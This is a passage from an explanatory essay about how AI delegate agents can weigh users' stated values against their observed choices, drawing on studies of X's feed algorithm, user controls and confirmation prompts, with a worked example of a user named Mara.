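The pool had only 20 tweets, half of them picked for engagement, so it may have included few polite ones from political opponents. Nobody used the re-sorted feed, so the study can't show whether people would have been happier with it or would have stopped reading.

More recent evidence suggests that some kinds of behavior agree with people's stated values much better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) and compared the users' rankings of 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, with the values expressed in posts. They measured agreement as a correlation, with 1 meaning that the two rankings matched perfectly.

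| Compared with users' stated values | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | .30 |
| Posts they reposted | .41 (Democrats), .28 (Republicans) |
| Posts they liked | .25 (Democrats), .22 (Republicans) |
| Posts they replied to | −.07 (Democrats), .06 (Republicans) |
| What the algorithm promoted | −.15 |

People followed accounts that shared their values, but often replied to posts to argue. X's algorithm gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like, which may be why it promoted values its users didn't hold. The mismatch was worse for Democrats (−.23) than for Republicans (−.04), and in a second study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive. Epstein and colleagues had data on only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and they haven't tested whether replies cause the mismatch.

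For a delegate agent, this weakens the contrast between statements and choices, because people's choices about whom to follow agreed with what they said they valued. When a user's behavior conflicts with their statements, the agent should first check whether it is counting the wrong behavior. For example, Mara's long replies to men who annoy her don't mean she wants to meet more men like them.

### Who sets the rule

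Unless someone deliberately decides how an agent handles these conflicts, its behavior will depend on how its language model was trained. Models differ in how often they follow a written instruction when it conflicts with the user's past choices.

The user is the natural person to decide, but Bernheim and Rangel show why this doesn't fully resolve the conflict. Mara could tell her agent to hold her to her savings plan, or to leave her alone on Fridays. But if the agent asks her in the morning whether to follow her morning order or her evening one, her answer is itself a morning choice. Asking at half past seven in the evening would favor the evening order. Asking her which answer to trust raises the same question.

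Users can also be bad at judging which method serves them better, as Ellis and Huang's participants were when they chose between an agent that used their prompt and one that used their choices. That is a factual question about accuracy, which a developer can answer by testing both methods on the user's past decisions. Whether Mara should sacrifice dinners for an apartment isn't a factual question of that kind, so her poor record at judging methods is no reason to take that decision away from her.

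Companies have the data to test methods, but their interests may differ from the user's. Khambatta and colleagues note that social media businesses profit from engagement, and suggest that policymakers encourage them to disclose what their algorithms optimize for and to give users more control. Someone could then ask for more about retirement savings and less celebrity gossip, even if they click more on the gossip. Controls alone may not be enough, since Milli and colleagues cite studies in which users who had them still struggled to get the recommendations they wanted.

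User control can also make decisions worse. In *Putting a human in the loop*, an experiment on automated advice, participants chose an algorithm's recommendation over a human's 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the recommendation raised that share by seven percentage points but made their decisions less accurate. The result is most relevant when a decision has a correct answer, and less so when the user is adjusting a choice to their own taste.

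Developers have at least three ways to put a rule into practice, and nobody appears to have compared them directly in delegate agents. The first is a fixed default, such as "requirements hold until the user changes them", which requires no effort from the user and makes the agent predictable. The default will be wrong for some people, and many of them may never find the setting that changes it.

If the agent explains its ranking, the user can catch a wrong inference. Mara's agent could write, "You asked for quiet, but you have twice chosen a cheaper place on a busy road, so I put rent first." She might reply that both quiet apartments had been too far from work. Explanations help only if people read them, and they could also make people more likely to accept a bad choice, just as an assistant's questions led people to accept flawed recommendations more often.

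Confirmation is most useful before a step that is hard to undo, such as buying a nonrefundable ticket, signing a lease or sending a first message to a stranger. If the agent also asks about every small purchase, users will probably start approving things without looking. Confirmation also works badly for rules that users make to protect themselves from temptation. If Mara's agent asks every Friday at half past seven whether she still wants to save for the deposit, it gives her a chance to abandon the plan when she is most tired. She could instead choose a setting that delays any change to the plan until the next morning, and she could still order dinner herself.
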